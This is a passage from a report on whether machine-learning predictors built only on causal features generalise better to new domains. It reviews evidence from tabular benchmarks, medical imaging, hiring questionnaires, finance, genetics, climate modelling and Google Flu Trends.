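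The clinic could also use a predictor between the causal and full ones. Suppose it knows that a new machine will be off by at most T in either direction, and uses (1 − w)·X1 + w·X2. The worst-case error is (1 − w)² + w² + w²T², which is smallest when w = 1/(2 + T²). If T is √2, the causal and full predictors both have a worst-case error of 1, but giving the breathing test a weight of one quarter reduces it to 0.75. The best weight approaches zero only as T grows without limit. Bühlmann describes anchor regression, which uses data to make a similar compromise. The person fitting the model chooses how large a shift to guard against, and one setting gives ordinary regression.

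### When a few new cases are available

A hospital that adopts a predictor from elsewhere can usually check its predictions against diagnoses of some of its own patients. Kostin and colleagues studied how much causal knowledge helps in that situation. They assigned numerical values to their skin cancer diagram, in which the disease has two causes and two symptoms. Both causes and one symptom shift by t between the old and new hospitals, while the other symptom keeps the same relation to the disease.

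The predictor based on the two causes has a mean squared error of 1 at the new hospital. Adding the stable symptom reduces this to 1/2. Using all four features gives 1/3 + t²/9, which is the lowest of the three until t reaches √(3/2), or about 1.22. Above that, the predictor that uses the causes and the stable symptom has the lowest error. The predictor that uses only the causes never has the lowest error, even though it has the worst-case guarantee.

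The hospital may not know which predictor is best, so Kostin and colleagues asked how many labelled patients it needs to find out. The answer depends on the margin, Δ, which is the difference in error between the best candidate and the others. If one candidate performs well, the number of new patients that is enough grows roughly as

log(number of candidate feature sets) / Δ

This assumes plenty of data from the old hospital and a minimum number of new patients, which depends on the number of features. Kostin and colleagues also proved that, with two candidates and far fewer than 1/Δ patients, no method can reliably get the benefit of the better one.

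In the skin cancer example, a shift of t = 3 gives the four-feature predictor an error of 4/3, which is 5/6 more than the stable predictor's. At t = 1.5 the difference is only 1/12, and the hospital needs about ten times as many patients to tell the two apart, but choosing the wrong one also adds only a tenth as much error. In linear models like this one, the error of an unstable predictor grows with t², so causal knowledge is useful mainly when shifts are large.

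A few labelled cases can partly replace causal knowledge. In simulations, Kostin and colleagues gave their method candidate lists based on full, partial or no causal knowledge. With four new patients and a medium shift, the longer lists, which reflected less causal knowledge, led to larger errors. With a large shift, all three versions had an error of about 1/2, because the unstable predictors were so inaccurate that four patients were enough to identify them. This could help a hospital that can diagnose patients quickly, but not a bank that waits two years to see who defaults.

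A predictor that uses only some of the causes can do worse than one that ignores causation and uses every feature. Kostin and colleagues consider two source hospitals that differ only in the first cause, so invariant causal prediction identifies only that cause. At the new hospital, where the second cause has also shifted, a predictor using only the first has an error of 2 + t², which is at least six times the error of the predictor that uses every feature, whatever the size of the shift.

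### Unmeasured causes

Few developers can record every cause of their target. Zuo and Wang (2026) show in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* how a missing cause can undermine the invariance argument even if the mechanism stays the same. Suppose a lender records income but not illness, and both affect default. In an epidemic year, more people default at every income level, so P(default | income) changes. A missed utility bill then helps predict default because it partly reveals the illness.

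In their model, a hidden cause H and a recorded cause C produce the target, and a third variable, X, serves as a proxy for H:

Y = H + C + e

X = H − C + u

All four sources of variation have mean 0 and variance 1. A predictor that uses only the recorded cause, C, misses by H + e, so its average squared error is 2. Since X + C equals H + u, a developer who also has the proxy, X, can estimate H as half of X + C, which reduces the error to 1.5. If the average of H then rises by m, the errors become 2 + m² and 1.5 + m²/4. For m = 2, the error is 6 with C alone and 2.5 with both C and X.

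The proxy becomes harmful if its link to H weakens enough, which in this model means adding noise to X with a variance above 2. This could happen to the lender if the utility company moved its customers to automatic payments, so that sick people no longer missed their bills.

Zuo and Wang propose using past domains to learn when to drop a proxy, then making that decision in a new domain from its features alone. For instance, a jump in the variance of X may mean that the proxy has become noisier. The OCC's recommended reports comparing new loan applicants with earlier ones could provide such a warning before anyone defaults. However, Zuo and Wang also show that a change in the hidden cause and a change in its proxy can look identical in the recorded features, even though the developer should keep the proxy in the first case and drop it in the second.

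Missing causes are probably common in lending, insurance and hiring, where the data are mostly tabular. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that the relation between features and target often changes in tabular data, and suggests that a frequent reason is missing data on relevant variables.

### Unknown causal diagrams

A developer also has to know which features are causes. Invariant causal prediction can help only if the available domains differ in the right ways, and Kostin and colleagues note that in practice it often returns no features. Searching also takes a lot of computation, because 30 features form more than a billion possible sets to test. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that even deciding whether two domains share a useful invariant predictor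 is NP-hard for linear models. Computer scientists do not expect any method to solve every case of such a problem quickly, though faster methods can work under extra assumptions.

Developers who guess the causal diagram wrong can end up discarding a real cause. Behnam and Wang (2026) explain in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* that causes and effects require different kinds of invariance. If a feature is a cause, the outcome should have the same distribution in every domain once the feature is known, whereas if it is an effect, the feature should have the same distribution in every domain once the outcome is known. Suppose a developer wrongly treats smoking as an effect of lung disease. Patients with the disease will include more smokers in a town where smoking is common, so smoking will fail the test for an effect and the developer will discard it.

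### Stable effects

In the skin cancer example, adding a stable symptom to the predictor based on causes alone halved its error. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) finds that using all stable features does not always give the best worst-case performance, so developers still have to choose carefully among them.

A feature that is an effect of the target can be most valuable when the mechanism behind the target changes, the case that the invariance argument excludes. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) shows how to use a stable effect to update a predictor without labelled cases from the new domain. Suppose a blood test averages 10 in people with a disease and 2 in people without it, at every hospital. At the old hospital, patients exposed to a chemical averaged 4. If p is the share of them who were ill, then 10p + 2(1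 − p) = 4, so p was 25%. At a new hospital, exposed patients average 6, which gives p = 50%. The new hospital can therefore tell, before diagnosing anyone, that illness is twice as common among its exposed patients as it was among those at the old hospital.

This works only if the disease affects the blood test in the same way at both hospitals, so the developer needs a reason to believe it does. If a rule required developers to state each feature's causal position, they would have to give that reason. Under a rule that allowed only causes, the hospital would keep using the old 25% figure until it had diagnosed enough patients to see that the figure was wrong.

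## What happens when causal and unrestricted predictors are compared on real data?

The invariance argument favours causal features when conditions change drastically, but we need data to learn how drastic real changes are. In comparisons on tabular data, such as surveys and hospital records, predictors that use every available feature have usually been more accurate than those restricted to causes, even in populations absent from the training data. On medical images, unrestricted predictors have sometimes failed badly because they learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

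### Sixteen tasks and three sets of features

Most of the recent debate responds to *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). Nastl and Hardt used 16 tasks, such as predicting who has diabetes, who is unemployed, who votes and which patients die in hospital. Each task's data were divided into domains, by race in the diabetes task, for instance, so they could train a predictor in some domains and measure its out-of-domain accuracy in another. Fourteen of the tasks and their divisions came from an existing benchmark, TableShift, so Nastl and Hardt did not choose those divisions to suit their hypothesis.

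The researchers chose the feature sets themselves. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences it. A wider set, the arguably causal features, also included features that may both influence the target and respond to it, and features whose influence is plausible but uncertain. They based these decisions on published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner.

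For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis, and insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease counted as effects of diabetes.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
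| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Food stamps | 28 | 25 | 12 |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each feature set, they trained models using neural networks, tree ensembles such as XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees), and methods designed to withstand distribution shift. They tried 50 settings of each method and picked the best using only data from the training domain, as a real developer would have to. The main comparison required training about 42,000 models.

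### All features won

In all 16 tasks, the predictors that used all features had the highest accuracy, up to the margin of error, both inside and outside the training domain. Predictors that used arguably causal features came second, and those that used only causal features came last. In seven tasks, the causal predictors did little more than always predict the most common answer.

The results give little support for accepting the lower accuracy of causal features in exchange for a smaller drop in a new domain. The drop was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in seven tasks. Causal features had a smaller drop only when predicting deaths in hospital, because those predictors gave everyone the most common outcome. The drops with all features and with arguably causal features were indistinguishable in 15 tasks.

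In five tasks, some features were effects of the target. Used alone, these features were no better than guessing the most common answer in the training domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly outside it. Yet adding them to the causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks.

Nastl and Hardt also tested algorithms that look for invariance themselves. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn a representation for which the same classifier is best in every training domain. Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises a model whose error varies between domains. Eight tasks had enough training domains for such methods, and they did not beat an ordinary model given the arguably causal features on any of them. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had similarly found that no such method consistently beat ordinary training on images.

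Kostin and colleagues give two reasons for results like these: the training domains often do not reveal which features are invariant, and the invariant features may predict weakly. In their skin cancer example, if the two source hospitals differ only in how common one cause is, IRM and REx learn the same predictor as ordinary training on all features.

Algorithms that infer causes from data did no better. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. Another algorithm listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly a result.

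### How robust was the finding?

Because Nastl and Hardt had probably misclassified some features, they trained another 468,000 models to test whether such mistakes could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none of these feature sets outperformed the full set.

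The exception was ASSISTments, a task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Several subsets of the features did better than the full set in the new domain, and all of them left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. The skill almost certainly affects whether a student gets the answer right, so here including a real cause made the predictor less reliable. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this. Perhaps schools teach the same skills at different times, so that a question on rounding is easy in one school and hard in another.

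Accuracy, their measure of success, was also fairly insensitive. Most people in the diabetes data do not have diabetes, so a model that always answers "no" is right more than 80% of the time. The plotted out-of-domain accuracies for this task, including that of the model that always answers "no", span about one percentage point, compared with about twenty for income. The findings still held with balanced accuracy, which gives each outcome equal weight.

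The small size of the strict causal sets is a more serious limit. A model that predicts death in hospital from five features is at a disadvantage against one that uses 7,491, whether or not the features are causal. The invariance argument also applies only when the set includes all the direct causes, which is unlikely with five features. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their results do not contradict the theory. They conclude that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, and that advocates of causal methods should produce real datasets where those methods predict better.

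### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the study's causal features often lacked the stability that the theory assumes. They measured how much each feature's relation to the target changed between domains in the three tasks where causal predictors lost by the most (income, public health coverage and voting). In the income task, this relation changed a lot for place of birth and race, which Nastl and Hardt had both classed as causal. It changed little or not at all for many of the non-causal features. Machlanski and colleagues concluded that either the causal labels were wrong or unmeasured causes were interfering.

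For public coverage, the unstable causal features included cognitive and vision difficulties. TableShift divides this task by disability status, so these features help define the domains and were very unlikely to have the same relation to coverage in both domains. The choice of domains may therefore have made the causal features look worse, at least in this task.

The reply explains why causal predictors did worse, but it doesn't show developers how to do better. Plots like these require labelled data from both domains, which a developer choosing features before deployment would not have. And if experts with access to the research literature can't identify the stable causes of income, developers required to do so will often fail too.

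Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case where the causal predictor wins. In a simplified version, the outcome is

y = x + s·r + e

where x is the causal feature, r is the other feature and e is chance, all independent with variance 1. In training, s = 1. A predictor that uses both features then has a mean squared error of 1, compared with 2 for a predictor that uses x alone. If s becomes −1 in the new domain, the first predictor's error rises to 5 and the second's stays at 2.

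For any other value of s, the error is 1 + (1 − s)² with both features and 1 + s² without r, so leaving r out reduces the error only when s is below one half, meaning that the link between r and the outcome has lost more than half its strength. The simulation's formula also adds r directly to the outcome, which makes r behave like a second cause whose effect has reversed. The simulation therefore shows the harm from any unstable feature, causal or not.

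### How much do non-causal features add?

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) compared the same three feature sets on eight TableShift datasets. The average out-of-domain accuracies show where the advantage of using all features comes from. Group DRO, one of the tested methods, minimises error in the training domain where it is highest.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
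|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

With XGBoost, the most accurate method, moving from causal to arguably causal features raised accuracy by 6.8 percentage points. Adding all the remaining features raised it by only another 0.3 points, and slightly reduced accuracy for three of the five methods. These are averages over five random, untuned settings, so differences of a point or less may not mean much.

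For a rule about features, the strictness of the causal standard matters more than which predictors did best overall. On these datasets, a rule requiring near-certainty that each feature is a cause would have lowered accuracy by about seven points. A rule that accepted any feature with a plausible causal influence would have barely lowered it, partly because it would have excluded so few features. In the readmission task, 42 of the 46 features met that standard.

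Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of larger feature sets to hidden causes that differ between domains. In their account, as in Zuo and Wang's model, the extra features can serve as proxies for those causes. For instance, a state's economic policy may influence both household income and who receives food stamps.

To test this, they measured how informative the features are about the target within each domain (conditional informativeness) and how informative the domain still is about the target once the features are known (concept shift). Their "sign consistency" score is the share of cases in which a quantity moved in the helpful direction when a larger feature set improved accuracy. With XGBoost, the score was 0.89 for both quantities, so larger feature sets that raised accuracy usually also reduced concept shift, which is consistent with their explanation.

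However, the estimates of concept shift have a problem. A yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information, yet the paper reports concept shifts of about 2 for seven of the eight datasets. The quantity also has to satisfy

concept shift = label shift + conditional covariate shift − covariate shift

For hospital readmission, the paper lists 2.032, but its own figures give 0.068 + 0.107 − 0.097 = 0.078. If the sign consistency scores rely on the same estimator, they are weak evidence. The paper also treats the presence of several kinds of shift as a sign of hidden causes, but separate changes in the features and the target could produce the same pattern. These problems do not affect the accuracy figures.

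### Causal guidance without a ban

A developer can also use causal information to guide the choice of features without excluding any. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) does this for automated feature engineering, in which software builds new features by combining existing ones, such as by dividing debt by income. CAFE first estimates a causal graph from the data and sorts the features into direct causes, indirect causes and others. Software agents then learn by trial and error which groups to combine, and receive extra reward for improvements that use likely causes.

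Malarkkan and colleagues used American census data to compare CAFE with the original features and with GRFG, a similar system without causal guidance. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Task and shift | Original features | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
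| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.39 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.37 | 0.79 → 0.72 |

CAFE lost 5% to 9% of its score under these shifts, compared with 13% to 18% for the original features and 22% to 51% for GRFG. Mined features can evidently be fragile in tabular data too, if software can build them from any combinations that predict well in the training data.

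These results do not reverse Nastl and Hardt's finding, because neither CAFE nor any predictor it was compared with was restricted to causes. Malarkkan and colleagues also chose the three shifts and the competing methods themselves. They generally used XGBoost with its default settings, so tuning might have improved the original features' score. To check whether the causal grouping mattered, they compared it with random groups and found that it did 5% to 12% better. But they reported this as an average across benchmark datasets, not for the census shifts.

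A second set of tests shifted the data by adding random noise to the features or rescaling them at random. At the highest intensity, CAFE's performance fell by 22% and GRFG's by 59%. These shifts resemble faulty measurement more than a move to a new population, and the results don't include the original features.

They also tested when CAFE loses its advantage. In a simulated industrial dataset, CAFE beat GRFG by 4.3% when they hid one true cause of the target and by 1.2% when they hid three. When they changed how the causes affect the target, CAFE kept its advantage under small and moderate changes but lost it under the largest.

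Causal information may help more when developers have to limit the number of features. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that each selected the same number of features from a dataset. The paper's own method, which favours features whose predictions are accurate and vary little between domains, had the best results on all 12 datasets. Invariant causal prediction came second on every one, ahead of standard methods that select features by correlation or importance. On a German credit dataset, for example, invariant causal prediction had an F1 of 0.712, compared with 0.665 to 0.705 for the standard methods.

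Invariant causal prediction did much better here than in Nastl and Hardt's study, where it usually found nothing. One difference is that here the researchers created the domains themselves, by dividing the data or altering chosen groups of features. They did not report how a model with all the features would have performed, so the experiment shows that stability is useful for choosing among features, but not that a developer should discard the others.

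### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The best-known failures of unrestricted predictors come from medical images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. A network trained on both sources ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 93.1% of the time on new X-rays from the same two places, but 81.5% of the time on X-rays from Indiana University.

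Radiologists had recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from the NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone predicted pneumonia well, with an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues showed that a network could identify the hospital from the image in more than 99.9% of cases.

The researchers then tested this explanation by selecting training images so that pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one. The tenfold difference improved the network's score on new images from the two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. With equal rates, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on those from the two hospitals. Balancing the data removed the benefit of using the shortcut without anyone having to explain what each feature inside the network represented.

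In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found the same problem in networks that detect COVID-19 from X-rays. Early in the pandemic, developers often took X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one collection and X-rays of patients without it from another. The networks were nearly perfect on held-out images from those collections but much less accurate on images from new hospitals. They relied partly on text markers at the edge of the image and on the patient's position.

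In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily such shortcuts arise. They trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoids beer or refried beans, and the networks did noticeably better than chance at both. An X-ray can reveal the clinic, the scanner and the patient's sex, all of which may be correlated with diet, even though the knee itself does not reveal what a person eats.

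### Why tables and images give different answers

"All features" in Nastl and Hardt's study often meant a list that people had already screened for relevance, because somebody usually decides what goes into a table. A census, for example, has a few dozen columns, each recording something its designers thought was worth asking about. A neural network that reads an X-ray builds its own features from every pixel, including the label in the corner, and nobody has screened those features.

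The shifts differ too. Nastl and Hardt point out that if domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and each kind has the same outcomes everywhere, the best predictor in one domain is also the best in the others. Moving from one American region to another may come fairly close to this. But a new hospital with a different scanner produces images unlike any in the training data, and the old link between scanner and disease may disappear. In the simplified simulation, the regional move corresponds to s falling from 1 to 0.8, where the extra feature still helps, and the new hospital corresponds to s falling to 0, where it does harm.

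The X-ray failures do not support a rule that allows only causes as features, because the cloudy patches a radiologist looks for are an effect of pneumonia. A network needs to avoid shortcuts, and a rationale could help by stating which part of the image should contain the evidence.

Hospital tables with thousands of automatically recorded columns fall somewhere between a census and an image. Nastl and Hardt name two hospital problems where causal methods might still be useful. One is predicting which pneumonia patients would die at home, where the asthma pattern misleads an ordinary model. The other is predicting deaths after a hospital changes its computer system. Nestor and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on the old system's item codes became much less accurate after such a change. Grouping the codes by what they measure, so that two codes for heart rate counted as one feature,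 made the models considerably more stable. This grouping required measurement evidence (level 3) but no theory of what causes death.

### Choosing clinical predictors by causal graph

Doctors often use prediction models far from where researchers developed them. *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 1,382 models for heart disease and related conditions. Other researchers had never tested 58% of them on new patients. In 81% of the tests that reported the comparison, the model distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients less well than in the original study. Most of the models were conventional and used a modest number of familiar medical variables, so choosing features that doctors recognise has not been enough to make models transfer well.

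Some methodologists recommend drawing a causal graph before choosing features. In *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, Piccininni and colleagues (2020) found in theory and simulations that a model with a single predictor is sometimes more likely to transfer to another setting if the predictor is a cause of the disease rather than an effect. But for accuracy within one setting, the best set of predictors contains the disease's direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. For example, a recent vaccination doesn't cause pneumonia, but it can explain a fever that would otherwise suggest pneumonia, so a developer who uses fever as a predictor should also record vaccinations.

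*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes cDEEP, an intensive-care model that uses only features identified as causal. In one test, the researchers trained it on patients aged 75 or under and tested it on older ones. In another, they trained it on patients admitted before 2014 and tested it on later admissions. They reported high accuracy on the older patients, but a fuller version of the model, cDEEP-full, did better. They noted that non-causal variables may contain information that the causal ones miss.

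## Do features chosen from theory outlast features mined from data?

The comparisons on census and hospital tables tested features that researchers had classed as causes of the target. Developers can also defend a feature with a theory that is less specific about causation, such as a psychologist's idea of what makes a good manager. Researchers in four fields have compared features chosen from theory with features mined from data. The theories ranged from expert judgment to the physics of moist air, and the results also varied widely.

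### Questionnaires about applicants' pasts

Employers have long asked job applicants about their schooling, hobbies and earlier jobs, information that psychologists call biodata. An empirical key scores each answer by how well past employees who gave that answer performed. With a rational key, a psychologist decides beforehand what each answer indicates and scores it accordingly.

Suppose one question asks how many school clubs the applicant led. A rational key for managers would give more points for leading more clubs, on the theory that this shows leadership. An empirical key might give the most points for exactly one club, if employees who had led one club performed best. "Theory" here means expert judgment, which often supplies only a plausible link (level 2).

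Critics have derided empirical keys as "dustbowl empiricism", as Mael (1993) recounts, because the keys do not explain why some people succeed. The critics also warned of shrinkage, the fall in a key's validity (the correlation between score and job performance) when it is applied to people whose records were not used to build it.

Empirical keys have nevertheless done well on new people. Rothstein (1990) cites reviews in which the average validity of biodata on new samples was .35 and .37, compared with .47 for tests of general cognitive ability. A typical figure for rational keys is .24. These averages come from different sets of studies, so part of the gap may reflect the jobs involved. But in 1982 Terry Mitchell and Richard Klimoski scored the same people's answers both ways. The empirical key lost more of its validity on new people but still predicted better than the rational one.

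Shrinkage depends on how many people a developer has data on. Among air traffic control trainees in the United States, it was nearly the same across scoring methods when the sample had at least 1,000 trainees. In smaller samples, some as small as 100, an empirical key shrank more than one built by factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike.

A key fitted at one employer may also work less well at another. In two field studies, *Applying theory to the black box* found that what an empirical key measured depended on how closely the new setting resembled the one where developers had fitted it. A separate comparison tested a random forest, which can learn more complicated patterns than an ordinary empirical key. Using the forest instead of the key raised validity from .382 to .412 at the company that supplied the data, but raised it less at a second company.

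Rothstein dealt with this problem without using theory. The developers of one questionnaire for supervisors kept only the data-scored items that worked in several firms, and the questionnaire remained valid when tested in 79 organisations. Selecting items this way is a practical use of invariance. Some employers still prefer rational keys, which score items according to theory, because they find them easier to defend in a lawsuit.

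### Stock predictors from journals and from brute force

Finance provides a larger test, because economists have published many ways of using company data to predict which stocks will earn the highest returns. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) compared 173 of these with predictors that required almost no thought: 29,315 ratios made by combining 242 accounting and market variables. One such ratio is the change in a company's inventories divided by its sales the year before.

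For each published predictor, they kept every ratio that had predicted returns with a t-statistic above 2 in the years the original article studied. About 6,000 ratios usually passed. Luck alone would produce fewer than 1,500, so most of those that passed probably had a real relationship with returns.

One study compared published stock predictors with predictors mined from data. It measured each predictor by the return from buying the tenth of stocks it ranked highest and betting against the tenth it ranked lowest. It scaled every predictor's return to 1% a month in the original years, then measured the return in the years after. Published and mined predictors both kept about half of their returns. The published ones kept two percentage points more, a difference of 0.02% a month.

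In this comparison, "theory" meant a peer-reviewed explanation. A predictor should last longer under some explanations than others. If a stock earns more because it is risky, investors will keep demanding the extra return for as long as the risk lasts. If it earns more because investors have mispriced it, the extra return should shrink once they notice. Chen and colleagues read the original articles and found that they attributed 34 predictors to risk and 105 to mispricing, and gave no clear explanation for another 34.

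The risk-based predictors lost 66% of their returns, compared with 43% for the others. That difference is only marginally significant because there are just 34 risk-based predictors, but the evidence that their returns decay is strong. Predictors backed by detailed mathematical models did worst. In one such model, companies that own a lot of real estate are riskier and should earn higher returns. The predictor backed by that model earned 0.01% a month from 2005, when its original data ended, until 2022.

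Chen and colleagues divide the decay into two parts:

expected decay = luck in the original years + fall in the true return

Suppose a predictor earned 1% a month, of which 0.2 points were luck, and its true return later fell from 0.8% to 0.5%. Its total decay is 0.5 points, with 0.2 from the loss of luck and 0.3 from the fall in true return. The number of candidates searched is not a separate term in this sum. A theory reduces decay only if it leads researchers to predictors whose returns depend less on luck or are more stable.

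They illustrated this with a much smaller search over useless data, building 3,160 portfolios from the letters in companies' stock symbols. For instance, they bought the stock of every company whose symbol starts with A and bet against those that start with B. The portfolios that passed the same statistical test earned roughly nothing afterwards. Mining accounting data worked because accountants and regulators had already decided which facts about a company were worth recording. The mined predictors therefore reflected some human judgment, though no theory of returns.

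Mining also found many of the economists' ideas using only data from 1963 to 1980. The strongest ratios in that data involved company investment, share issuance and inventory growth, which economists published papers on only decades later. The average return on these ratios did not fall between 1981 and 2004, but it then fell to about 40% of its original level, perhaps because easier access to information and the published papers helped investors notice these patterns.

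### Genetic scores in other populations

A polygenic score predicts a trait, such as height or disease risk, by adding up the small effects of many DNA variants. Scores developed on people of European ancestry lose much of their accuracy in other populations, partly because they rely on proxies. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant with no effect on a trait can still predict it if it usually occurs alongside one that affects it. In another population the two variants may occur together less often, which weakens the proxy, as happened with phone brand in the loan example.

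Biologists know something about which genetic variants are likely to matter. Some variants change a protein, and some lie in regions that have stayed nearly the same across 29 species of mammal, which suggests that changes there do harm. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging functional genomic annotations and genome coverage to improve polygenic prediction*, used 96 such annotations in a method called SBayesRC. The annotations raise or lower the initial probability that a variant has an effect and the likely size of that effect, and the method estimates each annotation's weight from the data. The "theory" here is evidence about what a piece of DNA does in general, not about how it affects a particular trait such as height or diabetes.

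In Europeans, adding annotations to a standard set of one million variants made the scores 3.2% more accurate. Using seven million variants without annotations improved accuracy by 2.8%, and doing both improved it by 14.2%. An annotation on a causal variant is of little use if the dataset contains only a neighbouring variant.

The scores developed on Europeans improved more in other groups, by 16.0% in people of South Asian ancestry, 22.6% in those of East Asian ancestry and 33.7% in those of African ancestry. These gains come from annotations and denser variants together, and they start from a low base. If the old score explained 10% of the variation in a trait among Europeans and 2.5% among people of African ancestry, the gains would raise those figures to 11.4% and 3.3%. The African figure would rise from 25% to only 29% of the European one.

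Annotations helped more when the original study was small, and they could partly replace data from the new population. For predicting traits in East Asians, European data with annotations improved on the standard method by 15.9%. A rival method that added a large Japanese dataset but no annotations improved on it by 17.4%, and SBayesRC, which used both annotations and the Japanese data, improved on it by 32.9%.

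Zheng and colleagues also tested an approach closer to banning unexplained features. They used annotations to pick the most promising million variants and discarded the rest. The resulting scores were less accurate than scores built from all seven million variants, with the annotations used only as weights.

*Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants* later tested scores that used only variants with a high estimated probability of being causal. The scores were fitted to 95,000 people and tested on 5,000 others. At a probability threshold of 90%, SBayesRC was at least 17% more accurate than the other methods. This suggests that annotations help identify the right variants when a developer can use only a few, though SBayesRC also differs from the other methods in other ways.

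### Climate models in a warmer world

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that may be 100 kilometres wide, too wide to represent individual storm clouds. Researchers therefore train neural networks on finer simulations to estimate how clouds, radiation and turbulence heat or dry each cell. These networks tend to fail when the climate changes. One worked in climates one or two degrees warmer than its training climate but made large errors at four degrees.

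*Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) used physics to change a network's inputs, one of which was specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Suppose air at some height can hold 10 grams in a cold climate. Its capacity grows by roughly 7% per degree, so after eight degrees of warming it can hold about 17 grams. Air with 8 grams is therefore 80% saturated in the cold climate but only 47% saturated in the warm one. A network that takes grams as input treats the two alike, although only the first is close to forming a cloud. In the warm climate it also receives values, such as 15 grams, that never occurred in training.

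Beucler and colleagues therefore replaced specific humidity with relative humidity, the percentage of saturation, which keeps nearly the same range of values as the climate warms. They replaced temperature with a measure of how strongly air from near the surface would keep rising. "Theory" here means established physical laws, which predict how warming changes each input. Their rationale is close to a stated causal position (level 4), because it includes what would break the link.

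In two atmospheric models, the researchers trained networks on simulations four degrees colder than a reference climate and tested them on simulations four degrees warmer than it. In a third model, the training and test climates were four degrees apart. They also trained networks on a planet covered in water and tested them on one with continents. With the transformed inputs, the networks remained accurate across this range of conditions. But the tests compared the networks' estimates with stored simulations rather than running the networks inside a climate model, where small errors can accumulate.

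The researchers relied on tests as well as physics to choose the transformations. They ranked several candidates by how well they carried over from the cold climate to the reference climate, then confirmed the ranking in the warmest simulations, which they had not used to produce it.

A newer method, *CERA* (2025), is designed to learn such inputs from data. It trains a network to compress the raw inputs into a representation that looks similar in different climates, then uses that representation to make predictions. In a direct comparison with the physics-based approach, it generalised well to a warmer climate and stayed accurate in the original climate. But different training runs found different solutions, and their performance varied. The method also needs inputs from both climates to align them. Beucler and colleagues deliberately avoided needing data from the warmer climate, because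 a network trained on historical observations cannot have any from the future.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is a well-known failure of a mined predictor. Google launched it in 2008 to predict, from people's searches, the flu levels that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reports with a delay. It missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, according to Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*, and Google revised it. From August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

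Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, gave two explanations for the overestimates. Google had searched 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points, so some terms matched by luck or because they were popular in winter. Google also kept changing its search engine, including the searches it suggested to users, so the same amount of flu could produce more flu searches. Google blamed news coverage of a severe flu season, which it said led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues thought the coverage might have contributed, but that it could not explain two years of overestimates.

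The explanations call for different remedies. More careful held-out testing could have removed terms that matched by luck. A written rationale might have helped with the changes to the search engine. If Google's engineers had written down that sick people search for their symptoms, they could have watched for anything else that prompts such searches, including news stories and Google's own search suggestions.

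However, the predictor could have been repaired without a theory. Lazer and colleagues found that the CDC's own data from three weeks earlier predicted current flu levels better than Google Flu Trends did. Combining the two and regularly recalibrating the result would have fixed most of the problem. These findings do not show that search terms chosen from theory would have lasted longer.

### When did theory help?

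| Field | What "theory" meant | Had it passed tests of its own? | What changed | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring questionnaires | A psychologist's view of what an answer reveals | Seldom | The people and the employer | Mostly no |
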